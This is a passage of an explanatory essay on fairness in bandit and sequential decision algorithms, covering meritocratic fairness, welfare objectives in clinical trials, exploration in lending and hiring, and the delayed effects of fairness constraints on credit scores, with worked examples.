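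For some functions, this constraint makes regret extremely large. Suppose applicants have $d$ yes-or-no features, and someone repays if they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous default. An ordinary learner can start by assuming all $d$ conditions are necessary. Whenever someone repays without meeting a condition, it crosses that condition off. Each such repayment removes at least one condition, and total regret is at most of order $k^2d$.

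This learner is unfair because it rejects people who would repay until an unexpected outcome corrects it. A fair learner can't assume that an unfamiliar applicant will default. Suppose there are three conditions, and applicants who meet only one of them have always defaulted, whichever one it was. Someone who meets the first and second might still repay, because repayment might require exactly those two. If applicants arrive in order of how many conditions they meet, starting with the fewest, and all of them default, the learner faces the same uncertainty with every new combination. There are $2^d$ combinations, and the regret of any fair algorithm can grow in proportion to that number. With 20 features and two groups, $k^2d$ is 80 and $2^d$ is over a million.

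Linear functions are much easier. The general conversion gives regret of order $T^{4/5}k^{6/5}d^{3/5}$ for them, and Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) improved this to $dk^2\sqrt T$ in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*. For four groups and five features, the first bound becomes informative after about 512,000 rounds and the second after about 6,400, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

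The follow-up also drops the assumptions that each group sends one applicant and that the lender picks exactly one. With a fixed number of loans, the algorithm accepts whole chains from the top down and draws lots for the remaining loans within the first chain that doesn't fit. With two loans for the four applicants in the table, each of the first three would have a 2/3 chance of getting one. With three loans, all three would get one.

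### A smaller price under friendlier conditions

The worst-case bounds hold even when applicants arrive in the least favourable order. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead studies a fixed set of options and people who arrive at random, as when a marketplace decides which seller to show each customer. Here the rule protects the sellers. It must hold in every round for every customer who could arrive, including rare types who never do. Zhang and Wang call this requirement uniform fairness.

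If each seller's expected reward is a linear function of the customer's features, the fairness constraint raises the best achievable regret from the order of $\log T$ to $\log^2 T$. The extra logarithm comes from customers for whom two sellers are nearly tied. If estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the share of customers with ties this close is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and choosing the wrong seller loses at most about $\varepsilon$ in reward each time, so the loss per round is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For an ordinary learner, $\varepsilon^2$ is about $1/t$, which adds up to $\log T$. A fair learner has to be nearly certain about every ranking in all $T$ rounds, so it must use wider confidence intervals, with $\varepsilon^2$ about $(\log T)/t$, which adds up to $\log^2 T$.

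At 10,000 rounds the logarithm is 9.2, so the penalty for fairness is modest but not trivial. Zhang and Wang also prove that no uniformly fair algorithm can do better in the worst case. For smooth functions that needn't be linear, and under some further conditions on how quickly the options separate, they show that fairness adds at most a power of $\log T$.

Ordinary algorithms drop an option as soon as they know it isn't the best. This is fair with two options, since the other one must be better, but it can be unfair with more than two, because the dropped option may still be better than one that remains.

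In a simulation with ten options and 5,000 rounds, the fair linear algorithm made far fewer unfair choices than three standard learning algorithms, and its regret was on a similar scale. These results don't overturn the $k^3$ bound, because they treat the number of options as fixed and the linear result assumes that every option is clearly the best for some share of customers. Each option therefore keeps producing useful data, but a weak candidate in a hiring pool may never get the chance to.

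### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness can also constrain exploration. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study two options with linear rewards. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ gets the first option, they require

$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\quad\text{for all } x,x'.$$

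A small $L$ makes the constraint strict. Unlike meritocratic fairness, this rule conflicts with the best policy even when the lender knows everything, because the best policy switches abruptly from one option to the other where their rewards are equal.

Suppose a lender offers two loan products and applicants have a single feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first product's repayment rate exceeds the second's by $x-0.5$. Without the constraint, everyone above 0.5 gets the first product. With $L=2$, the probability of getting it has to rise gradually, from 0 at $x=0.25$ to 1 at $x=0.75$, so someone at $x=0.4$ gets the worse product 30% of the time. When $L$ is at least 1, the constraint lowers the average repayment rate by $1/(24L^2)$, which is about 10 fewer repaid loans per 1,000 at $L=2$ and 2.6 fewer at $L=4$.

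Xue and colleagues prove that, more generally, the loss from the rule is of order $1/L^2$ once $L$ is large enough. The rule affects only people within about $1/L$ of the switching point, and the loss from choosing the wrong option for any of them is at most proportional to $1/L$.

This loss never goes away, so Xue and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that obeys the rule. Up to logarithms, the regret for $d$ features is of the order

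$$\sqrt T+T^{(d-2)/(d-1)},$$

where the second term applies only if $d\ge4$. The first term is the usual cost of learning the rewards. The second is due to fairness, because the best gradual transition depends on who is near the boundary. If most people near one stretch of it do better with the first product, the probability of getting that product should be higher there. The lender therefore has to learn how people are distributed along the whole boundary, which an unconstrained lender could ignore.

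The fairness term dominates when there are many features. For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, while the fairness term is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten. Xue and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for one common measure of distance, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Regret grew more slowly in simpler cases, roughly like $\sqrt T$ in symmetric simulations with four features. In a simulation designed to make the boundary hard to learn, it grew like $T^{0.65}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$.

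The experiments on real data measured how often the algorithm predicted correctly while it was still learning. After 32,768 rounds, relaxing $L$ from 0.25 to 4 raised this accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on US income data and from 54.0% to 57.5% on employment data. The features had been compressed to three, so these tests fall outside the range where the fairness part of regret dominates.

### Quotas, proportional exposure and rank within a group

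Other rules are easier to follow while learning, but they may keep reducing the learner's reward indefinitely. A minimum quota guarantees every option at least a fixed share of choices, either throughout or only in the long run. Exposure in proportion to merit gives each option a probability of being chosen that is proportional to its value, or to an increasing function of its value.

The table shows each rule applied to the four applicants' categories. The lender has already learned the categories' true repayment rates, which are 72%, 60%, 50% and 30%.

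| Rule | Shares of loans | Repaid loans lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic fairness | 100% / 0% / 0% / 0% | 0 |
| 5% quota for each category | 85% / 5% / 5% / 5% | 38 |
| Exposure in proportion to repayment rate | 34% / 28% / 24% / 14% | 145 |

Meritocratic fairness reduces reward only in the early rounds. The other two rules keep reducing it by the same amount in every later round, so their regret against the unconstrained best policy grows in proportion to $T$. However, they prevent one category from being chosen every time, and they keep producing data about every category. A lender that needs few rounds to learn, or whose applicants change over time, might reasonably prefer a small quota. But a quota only protects categories, so the lender could still favour a worse applicant within one.

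*Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) applies the proportional rule to choosing several options at once, and measures each option's merit by its contribution to the joint result. In its experiments, an algorithm with fixed exposure quotas chose options at rates that didn't match their merit. An algorithm designed to find the best options chose those more often than their merit justified and rarely chose the others.

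In *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022) redefine merit as a candidate's rank within their own group, and choose the candidate with the highest rank. Their motivating cases include groups whose measured performance is lower because of discrimination, and academic fields with very different citation rates.

Suppose values in group A are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, and those in group B between 0.3 and 0.7. A group B candidate with a value of 0.6 is better than 75% of that group. A group A candidate with a value of 0.65 is better than only 37.5% of group A, so the rule picks the candidate from group B. If one candidate from each group applies in every round, each group gets half the places in the long run. The average value of those chosen is 0.667, compared with 0.708 under the ordinary best policy, a permanent loss of about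 42 in total value per 1,000 rounds.

The algorithm estimates rewards from the first half of its past data and each group's reward distribution from the second half, then picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank. It doesn't need a separate exploration phase, because this rule keeps selecting from every group. With $K$ candidates per round, regret measured in ranks is of the order $K^3+\sqrt{dT}$, although early choices can still favour a lower-ranked candidate. The proof assumes that candidates from different groups are statistically independent.

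Grazzi and colleagues tested the method on US census data from the six largest ethnic groups, with estimated income as the reward. The method selected about the same percentage of candidates from each group, while two standard algorithms selected smaller percentages from four of the six. Its ordinary regret was lower than random selection's. The rule treats every difference between groups as irrelevant to merit. This suits cases where the difference comes from biased measurement or unequal opportunity, but it is hard to justify where the candidates will perform differently and the difference matters for the job.

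### When the reward is biased

Meritocratic fairness defines merit as the decision-maker's reward. If the reward is profit, a richer borrower who takes out a larger loan may count as more deserving than a more reliable one. If the reward is a performance review, the rule protects the reviewers' prejudices.

Suppose an employer's review scores are 0.1 too low for women on average. A woman whose true performance is 0.70 then gets 0.60 on average, and a man at 0.65 gets 0.65. Once the algorithm is certain of the difference in average scores, it chooses the man every time. The rule, applied to the reviews, forbids giving the woman a better chance than the man, although she is the better candidate. The employer's records would show no regret and no violation of the rule, because both are calculated from the reviews.

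In their follow-up, Joseph and colleagues reply that the definition assumes an accurate measure of quality and offers a minimal guarantee while the algorithm learns and uses that measure. They don't claim that it corrects past injustice or biased data. This is a fair description, and it makes the rule much more convincing when quality is measured by loan repayments than by supervisors' opinions. The original version does deal with one kind of bias, because it gives each group its own function from features to rewards. The algorithm can therefore learn that the same SAT score predicts different results in different groups, but it can't learn that the recorded results are wrong.

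Zhang and Wang consider someone who manipulates the early feedback about two sellers who are equally good for some customers. The algorithm may then drop one of them for those customers and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The number of unfair choices grows in proportion to $T$, but the total manipulation needed grows only as a power of $\log T$. Because the two sellers are equally good for those customers, regret hardly changes, and a company that monitors only its rewards wouldn't notice.

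Their remedy is to explore for longer and widen the intervals according to the largest total distortion the designer expects, $C$. This restores the fairness guarantee and raises regret to the order of $\log^2T+C$, but the designer must know $C$ in advance.

A persistent prejudice is harder to handle than a brief manipulation. If half of 10,000 reviews mark someone down by 0.1, $C$ is 500, while $\log^2T$ is 85. As long as the prejudice continues, $C$ grows with the number of reviews, so the intervals never shrink below a fixed width. The algorithm would keep drawing lots between candidates whose order the prejudice might have reversed. That would be fair to the woman in the example, but only if the employer had accepted beforehand that its reviews could be wrong by that much.

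## Who bears the cost of exploration

Meritocratic fairness protects candidates who compete to be chosen. In a clinical trial, the options are treatments, and the people who need protection are the patients who receive them before anyone knows which works best. Ordinary regret adds up the losses of all patients, so a trial can give its first hundred patients a useless treatment and still score well if thousands of later patients do well.

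### From the average patient to the worst-treated one

Let $m_t$ be the benefit that patient $t$ can expect before treatment, averaged over the results the trial might have seen by then and over its own random choices. The generalised mean combines the benefits of $T$ patients into one number:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the benefit of the worst-treated patient, the standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose nine patients can expect a benefit of 0.9 and a tenth only 0.1:

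| $p$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

A trial that offered all ten patients a benefit of 0.6 would be worse by the first two measures and better by the other three. Regret is now the best treatment's average benefit minus $M_p$.

This objective protects each patient's chance of getting a treatment that works, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If one treatment in ten works and the trial picks the first patient's treatment at random, that patient has a 10% chance of getting the right one. A trial that always starts with the same treatment may give the first patient no chance, which makes welfare zero for every negative $p$. But a fair draw doesn't help a patient who gets a useless treatment. The mathematics also assumes that no treatment is harmful on average, so doctors have to screen out dangerous ones beforehand.

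### How much strictness costs

Mild versions of the fairness objective barely reduce performance. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) starts from an example in which UCB fails on its own. In a trial with $T$ patients, one treatment always works and the other has a near-zero success rate of $(2e)^{-T}$. If the first patient gets the bad treatment, the geometric mean of the patients' chances of success stays below 0.19, even if everyone else gets the good one.

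Their remedy, Welfarist-UCB, first assigns all the treatments equally often in random order. Once one treatment is clearly beneficial, the algorithm switches to ordinary UCB. For any $p$ from 0 to 1, its regret with $k$ treatments is of order $\sqrt{k/T}$, up to logarithmic factors, the same as for average welfare.

Stricter objectives are more expensive. Write $q=-p$, so that a larger $q$ gives more weight to the worst-treated patients. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, proved in July 2026 that in the worst case no algorithm can achieve regret below the order of

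$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k^{\max(1,q)}}{T}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in patients' results. They also found an algorithm, UCB-HARE, that matches this bound up to logarithms. Up to $q=1$, the rate is therefore the same as for average welfare. Above 1, regret scales as $\sqrt{k^q/T}$.

With ten treatments, $q=3$ and $\sigma=1$, the formula gives $\sqrt{1000/T}$ instead of $\sqrt{10/T}$, so regret is ten times as high. Reaching a regret of 0.1 takes about 100,000 patients instead of 1,000. For a trial of ten treatments, the table shows the number of patients needed as a multiple of the number needed under average welfare, ignoring constants and logarithms.

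| Strictness $q$ | Best possible | Guarantee for Welfarist-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |

The constants left out of the table also grow with $q$. Few trials could recruit a hundred times as many patients, so in practice choosing a strict objective means accepting a larger shortfall.

The proof uses a trial in which one treatment has benefit $\mu$ and the others have none. With ten treatments, the first patient has a 1/10 chance of getting the good one. At $q=3$ this adds $(1/10)^{-3}=1000$ to the sum inside the generalised mean, compared with 8 for a patient with an even chance and 1 for a patient certain to get it. The trial therefore needs to raise patients' chances quickly, but information arrives slowly, at a rate at most proportional to the next patient's chance of getting the good treatment. The total penalty is at least of the order $k^q\sigma^2/\mu^2$,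 which causes regret of about $\sigma^2k^q/(\mu T)$. This regret grows as $\mu$ shrinks, because the good treatment becomes harder to find, but regret can never exceed $\mu$. The worst case is therefore where $\sigma^2k^q/(\mu T)$ equals $\mu$, at $\mu=\sigma\sqrt{k^q/T}$, which gives the bound.

### Pairing each risky choice with a safe one

Testing all ten treatments equally keeps every patient's chance of getting the good one near 1/10 until the test is over. UCB-HARE instead puts the treatments in a random order and tests the one in position $r$ with a frequency proportional to $1/r$. With ten treatments, the first in the order gets about 34% of the tests and the last about 3%. The trial soon collects a lot of data on a few treatments, and the good one may be among them.

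UCB-HARE handles patients in pairs:

1. One patient gets the next treatment on the testing schedule.
2. The other gets the "anchor", the treatment whose confidence interval has the highest lower end, provided that this lower end is above zero.
3. A coin toss decides which of the two patients comes first.

Both patients get the scheduled treatment until the trial has found an anchor. Once it has an anchor and enough data on every treatment, it switches to UCB. Each patient has an even chance of receiving the anchor, which needn't be the best treatment but must be good enough to keep their expected benefit from falling close to zero.

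One simulation had 200 options, five with average rewards between 200 and 1,000 and the rest with average rewards of 10. Expected reward stayed at about 25 throughout Welfarist-UCB's testing phase, but under UCB-HARE it rose in steps as the algorithm found better anchors. In other simulations with $q$ at 10 and 20, both algorithms' regret flattened because the worst round dominated the result. No algorithm can do much about this, since the first patient arrives before there are any data to learn from.

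### Sharing the burden between groups

In some trials, researchers can choose which group of patients to learn from. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) considers two groups that can both take a shared treatment, though each also has a better treatment of its own. Researchers have to give the shared treatment often enough to establish that it is worse.

Suppose the shared treatment works for 50% of patients, group A's own treatment for 60% and group B's for 80%. Each test of the shared treatment lowers expected recoveries by 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B. If group A needs 180 test results, from either group, to rule out the shared treatment, group B needs only 20, because a gap three times as large takes about a ninth as many tests to detect.

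| Rule | Tests in A / B | Recoveries lost in A / B | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 180 / 20 | 18 / 6 | 24 |
| Smallest total loss | 180 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 18 |
| Nash bargaining | 170 / 10 | 17 / 3 | 20 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 135 / 45 | 13.5 / 13.5 | 27 |

Running every test on group A, the group with the worse alternative, minimizes total loss. Group B then gets the knowledge without undergoing any tests, and group A gains nothing from cooperating. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, including a standard version of UCB, has this defect.

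Their alternative starts from what each group would lose if it learned alone. If $u_g$ is the loss that group $g$ avoids by cooperating, Nash bargaining maximises

$$\sum_g\log u_g.$$

A group that gains nothing makes this sum minus infinity, so by this measure the second row of the table is as unfair as possible. In the Nash solution, group A avoids 1 lost recovery and group B avoids 3. Moving one more test from A to B would raise A's gain by 0.1 and lower B's by 0.3. Each change is 10% of that group's gain, so the two cancel out in the sum.

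The Nash solution avoids 4 lost recoveries in total, while the policy with the fewest total losses avoids 6. Baek and Farias prove that with $G$ groups, the Nash solution achieves at least a share of order $1/\sqrt G$ of the largest possible reduction in total regret. They also simulated dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. The Nash solution spread the reduction in regret more evenly across racial and age groups than a regret-optimal policy did, but its total regret was slightly higher.

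The last row of the table applies the Rawlsian standard to groups. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, minimise the regret of whichever group has the most. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, repeatedly identifies the options that could still be best for some group and divides the tests so that no group loses too much. Its worst-case regret is within a factor of about $\log^2T$ of the best possible.

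The benefit of cooperation depends on how much the groups' options overlap. If the groups have no options in common, sharing data doesn't help. If four equally large groups all have the same options, sharing data cuts the worst-off group's regret by about half, and with 100 such groups it cuts it by about nine-tenths.

In the two-group example, however, the min-max rule is hard to defend. It makes group B lose 13.5 recoveries, more than twice what it would lose alone, and the total loss is the highest in the table. Most of group B's 45 tests would come after the trial had established that the shared treatment was worse for them. Nash bargaining avoids this because it never leaves a group worse off than it would be alone.

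### When a larger group's data do harm

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that one group's presence can make results worse for another, even though it adds data. In the paper's example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either.

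An algorithm that favours uncertain options sends those few drivers over the bridge it knows less about. That is the bottom bridge when the majority is present, but it would be the top one if the minority were alone. The majority's presence raises the minority's regret from a constant to the order of $\sqrt T$ when the top bridge is better, and lowers it when the bottom bridge is better. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results.

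The harm is small in this example. The gap between the bridges is set at $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.001 for a million drivers. Only 2,500 of them have a choice, so if the reward is arriving on time, sending them all the wrong way causes an average of 2.5 extra late arrivals. Baek and Farias add that the harm depends on matching the gap to a fixed number of drivers, and that it disappears in the long run if the gap stays the same. This is more reassuring for a navigation service than for a trial that ends after 500 patients.

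A greedy algorithm always picks the option that currently looks best, so it does not experiment on current users to benefit later ones. In general it can get stuck on a bad option, but if users' features vary enough, the data become informative without deliberate exploration. Raghavan and colleagues prove that under such conditions a greedy algorithm nearly matches the best possible regret, and that the harm to the minority nearly vanishes.

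### The applicants a lender never learns about

A lender can't count on this natural variety, because a refused loan produces no repayment outcome to learn from. While exploration in a medical trial disadvantages the patients it is tried on, loan applicants may be disadvantaged when no lender explores by lending to them.

Suppose a lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so it needs a repayment rate above 70% to profit. Each year, 100 people from one group apply with an unusual kind of credit file. The lender believes 60% of them would repay, but the true figure is 80%. It refuses them all, so after ten years its estimate is still 60%. The mistake costs the lender an expected $100 per applicant, or $10,000 a year, and each year 80 people who would have repaid go without a loan.

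The opposite mistake, overestimating repayment, corrects itself. If the lender expected 80% of applicants to repay and the true rate were 60%, it would approve all 100 and see about 40 defaults. Underestimates persist under selective labels because rejected applicants produce no repayment data.

Now suppose the lender approves 10 of the 100 at random each year. After five years it has results for 50 loans, about 40 of them repaid, so it estimates a repayment rate near 80%, with a standard error of 6 points. If its original belief had been right, it would have lost about $1,000 a year on these test loans.

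*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a lender that starts out too strict can't recover if it updates its rule without ever approving kinds of applicants it previously refused. Many learning algorithms update this way once they make no mistakes on the data they have. Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated a new bank using real distributions of US credit scores. The bank first lent only above a chosen score, then trained a model on 10,000 sampled scores. Starting at 650 or higher led to essentially useless decisions, while a more lenient start could lead to nearly optimal ones. The strict banks' models satisfied demographic parity, presumably because they gave almost everyone the same answer.

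Their solution is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender then weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so someone who had a 10% chance counts ten times. The weighted data represent the whole applicant population, so the lender can use them to estimate both profit and fairness. Very small chances make the estimates unreliable, because a few people get enormous weights.

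In a test on the COMPAS data, where acceptance meant release, fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first than policies that explored. The exploring policies soon overtook them, and halfway through the 200 steps their total benefit was higher, even counting what they lost while learning. They also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants, although the test imposed no fairness constraint. But the test treated the recorded outcomes as ground truth, and those records probably suffer from selective labels too.

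### An exploration bonus in hiring

Employers have the same problem, since they learn little about applicants they don't interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses data on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and 90% of interviews didn't lead to a hire.

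The study trained two models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then simulated their choices for the next 16 months. The supervised model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploration model added a bonus for unusual applicants:

$$\text{score}(x)=\hat y(x)+1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}.$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the prediction, $\bar x$ is the average applicant in the training data, and $V$ is a matrix that measures how much those applicants varied. If there were only one yes-or-no feature and 2,500 past interviews, the square root for someone with the feature would be 0.20 if 1% of past interviewees had it, and 0.02 if half did. The bonus shrinks as the company interviews more people of that kind.

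| Share of interviews or hires | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees who are hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Their share of the supervised model's selections was about a third of that figure, while their share of the exploration model's selections was nearly twice it. The exploration model improved both diversity and the hiring rate compared with the recruiters. It produced about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, which is plausibly a short-run effect of exploring. It also breaks the rule of meritocratic fairness because it is a version of UCB.

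The model had no diversity target. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It also chose better candidates than a supervised model with group quotas.

The hiring rates are estimates, because the recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred those people's results from similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data don't show, but recruiters saw only the online application. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters interviewed were no more likely to be hired than the people lenient recruiters interviewed.

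A more direct check used only people who had real interviews. Each model picked the half it ranked highest. The company had hired 17% of the people picked only by the exploration model, and 6% of those picked only by a model of the recruiters' choices. When the exploration model was compared in the same way with the supervised model, its hiring rate was slightly higher, at 11% compared with 8%, so the 5-point loss may be an overestimate.

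Still, this is a retrospective study of one company, and it measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be prejudiced. Li and colleagues also note that the gains in diversity from the bonus won't last if the newly selected groups do worse in interviews.

### Is it acceptable to experiment on people?

Kilbertus and colleagues concede that full randomisation can be unethical, since a court would have to release defendants by coin flip. The objection also applies to smaller lotteries. They disadvantage one person to benefit strangers, usually without that person's consent, and whoever loses the draw gets no reason related to their own case.

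One reply is that useful exploration needs far less randomness than a coin flip. Kilbertus and colleagues propose approving everyone the model expects to be profitable and holding a lottery only among the rest, with lower chances for riskier applicants, so nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have got. This works when the lender can make extra loans, but a company with only 100 interview slots would have to take a slot from someone it would otherwise have interviewed.

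Exploration also doesn't have to be random. A lender could approve every twentieth applicant it would normally refuse, though two people with identical files would still get different answers. The hiring bonus treats identical applicants identically as long as the model doesn't change between them, and the company can explain that an applicant received it because the company knows little about people with that background.

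Defenders of exploration can also argue that existing procedures are often lotteries already. In the hiring study, applicants were assigned to recruiters by chance, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. This produced useful data, though nobody had designed the process for that purpose.

The strongest reply is that refusing to explore also harms the people whom a lender or employer keeps rejecting because of an untested belief. The strength of this reply depends on who would be harmed by a failed experiment. A bad interview wastes a few hours of the company's time. A defaulted loan damages the borrower's credit record as well as the lender's profits, so the lender should keep its test loans small. When a court releases a defendant to learn whether its risk estimate was too high, a mistake may lead to a crime against someone who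 had no part in the decision.

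## Fairness constraints when decisions change the population

Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit score, and defaulting damages it. A fairness constraint that steers loans towards a group therefore changes that group's later scores, sometimes for the worse. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) works out when this happens.

### Eighty extra defaults

In their credit model, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score, a default takes away 150, and a refusal leaves the score as it was. Let $\pi_g(x)$ be the share of group $g$ with score $x$, $\tau_g(x)$ the chance that the lender approves those people, and $\rho(x)$ their chance of repaying. The group's average score then changes by

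$$\Delta\mu_g=\sum_x \pi_g(x)\,\tau_g(x)\,\big[75\,\rho(x)-150\,(1-\rho(x))\big].$$

The lender with perfect foresight from the first section has 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B. Without a constraint, it approves the 160 people in group B who would repay, who together gain 12,000 points, or 30 per member of the group. If demographic parity makes the lender accept 60% of both groups, it also approves 80 people in group B who default. They lose 12,000 points, which cancels the gain.

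| Rule | Approved, A / B | Defaults | Average score change, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 360 / 160 | 0 | +45 / +30 |
| Demographic parity at 60% | 360 / 240 | 80 | +45 / 0 |
| Demographic parity, 5-point slack | 360 / 220 | 60 | +45 / +7.5 |
| Demographic parity at 50% | 300 / 200 | 40 | +37.5 / +15 |
| Demographic parity at 40% | 240 / 160 | 0 | +30 / +30 |

Parity at 60% closes the gap in acceptance rates, but the gap in average scores grows by 45 points instead of 15. A profit-seeking lender would choose 60% only if a default cost it less than 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. Otherwise it would lower the other group's acceptance rate to 40%. Parity can't help group B in this example, because every creditworthy member already has a loan.

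### When a constraint helps and when it harms

Real lenders refuse many people who would repay, so a constraint can do more good. Using Liu and colleagues' numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above about 67%. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that chance to be above 80% to expect a profit. People between the two thresholds would on average gain from loans that the lender doesn't want to make. A constraint helps if it gets these people loans, but it does harm if it extends lending to people whose chance of repayment is well below 67%.

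Suppose a group of 400 applicants consists of four equal bands, whose members repay with probability 90%, 75%, 60% and 40%. The lender approves the applicants most likely to repay first.

| Share of group approved | Average score change | Compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the lender's own choice) | +13.1 | |
| 50% | +17.8 | Better |
| 75% | +14.1 | Slightly better |
| 90% | +5.1 | Worse |
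| 100% | −0.9 | Worse, and scores fall |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these changes the outcome curve, which always rises to a single peak and then falls. If a lender needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than borrowers need to gain, then without a constraint it stays on the rising side or at the peak, and its lending can't lower a group's average score. A lender that made money even on borrowers who usually default would not meet this condition.

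Demographic parity is most likely to overshoot when the disadvantaged group is small. Bad loans to a small group cost the lender little in total, so it sets the common acceptance rate close to the one it prefers for the majority. Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but it can lead to too little lending. If a few people in the disadvantaged group have excellent scores and most have poor ones, a lender without the constraint may already approve a larger share of the creditworthy people there than in the other group. Equalising the two shares can then reduce lending to the disadvantaged group.

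Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not lower it, and their effects were similar. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three policies lowered it.

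The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group, because the lender then starts out lending that group too little and the constraint can help more before it causes too much lending. The case would also be stronger if a refusal did lasting damage. In the standard model, a refused applicant stays where they were, so the harm of refusal appears only as a growing gap between the groups.

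As an alternative to comparing groups, Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender maximise the disadvantaged group's average score change, subject to a cap on the profit it gives up. In the example, the lender would approve 50% of the group if the cap allowed, giving up half its profit on that group. This method requires the lender to predict how loans affect borrowers, which is harder than predicting who repays.

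Looking at only one round can also be misleading. In 2020, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated the same lending problem over many rounds. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found equal opportunity lowered the disadvantaged group's long-run outcomes, while profit maximisation did not. Other assumptions can also change the result. In a 2020 paper covered by VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, a constraint helped only if the "leg-up" from being accepted outweighed a "lack of motivation" among people who no longer needed to improve as much.

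### When the lender gains too

A fairer policy can benefit the lender once scores have changed. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on a borrower with a five-sixths chance of repaying. Suppose repaying would raise that borrower's chance to 90%. The next loan would then earn an expected 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults instead, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Over the two rounds, the lender therefore expects to earn $5/6\times0.4\approx0.33$ times the profit on a repaid loan more by making the first loan than by refusing it.

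Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with the US credit scores. Their lender puts a weight between 0 and 1 on the rejection rate of the worst-off group and the remaining weight on its own losses. For small weights, some fairer policy was at least as good for both sides after scores had changed, and strictly better for one. The table shows the smallest weight for which no such policy existed. The lender's own preferred cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

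| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight | Cut-off for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When the lender instead tried to equalise the two rejection rates, it raised the white cut-off as well. This levelling down was bad for the lender too, because the lost business outweighed the gains.

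These results make the fairer policies look somewhat better than they are. The comparison counts the lender's losses only after scores have changed, so it leaves out the extra losses in the first round. The simulation also lowers the score of everyone the lender refuses by 50 points, which Liu and colleagues' model does not do.

A gain for the lender also doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. In another simulation, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score, while defaulting lowered it by 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy on average, but the lender's decisions became more accurate because it could correctly refuse people whose scores had dropped when they defaulted on its earlier loans. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured profit instead of accuracy, the lender's apparent gain disappeared.

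### Fairness by long-term value

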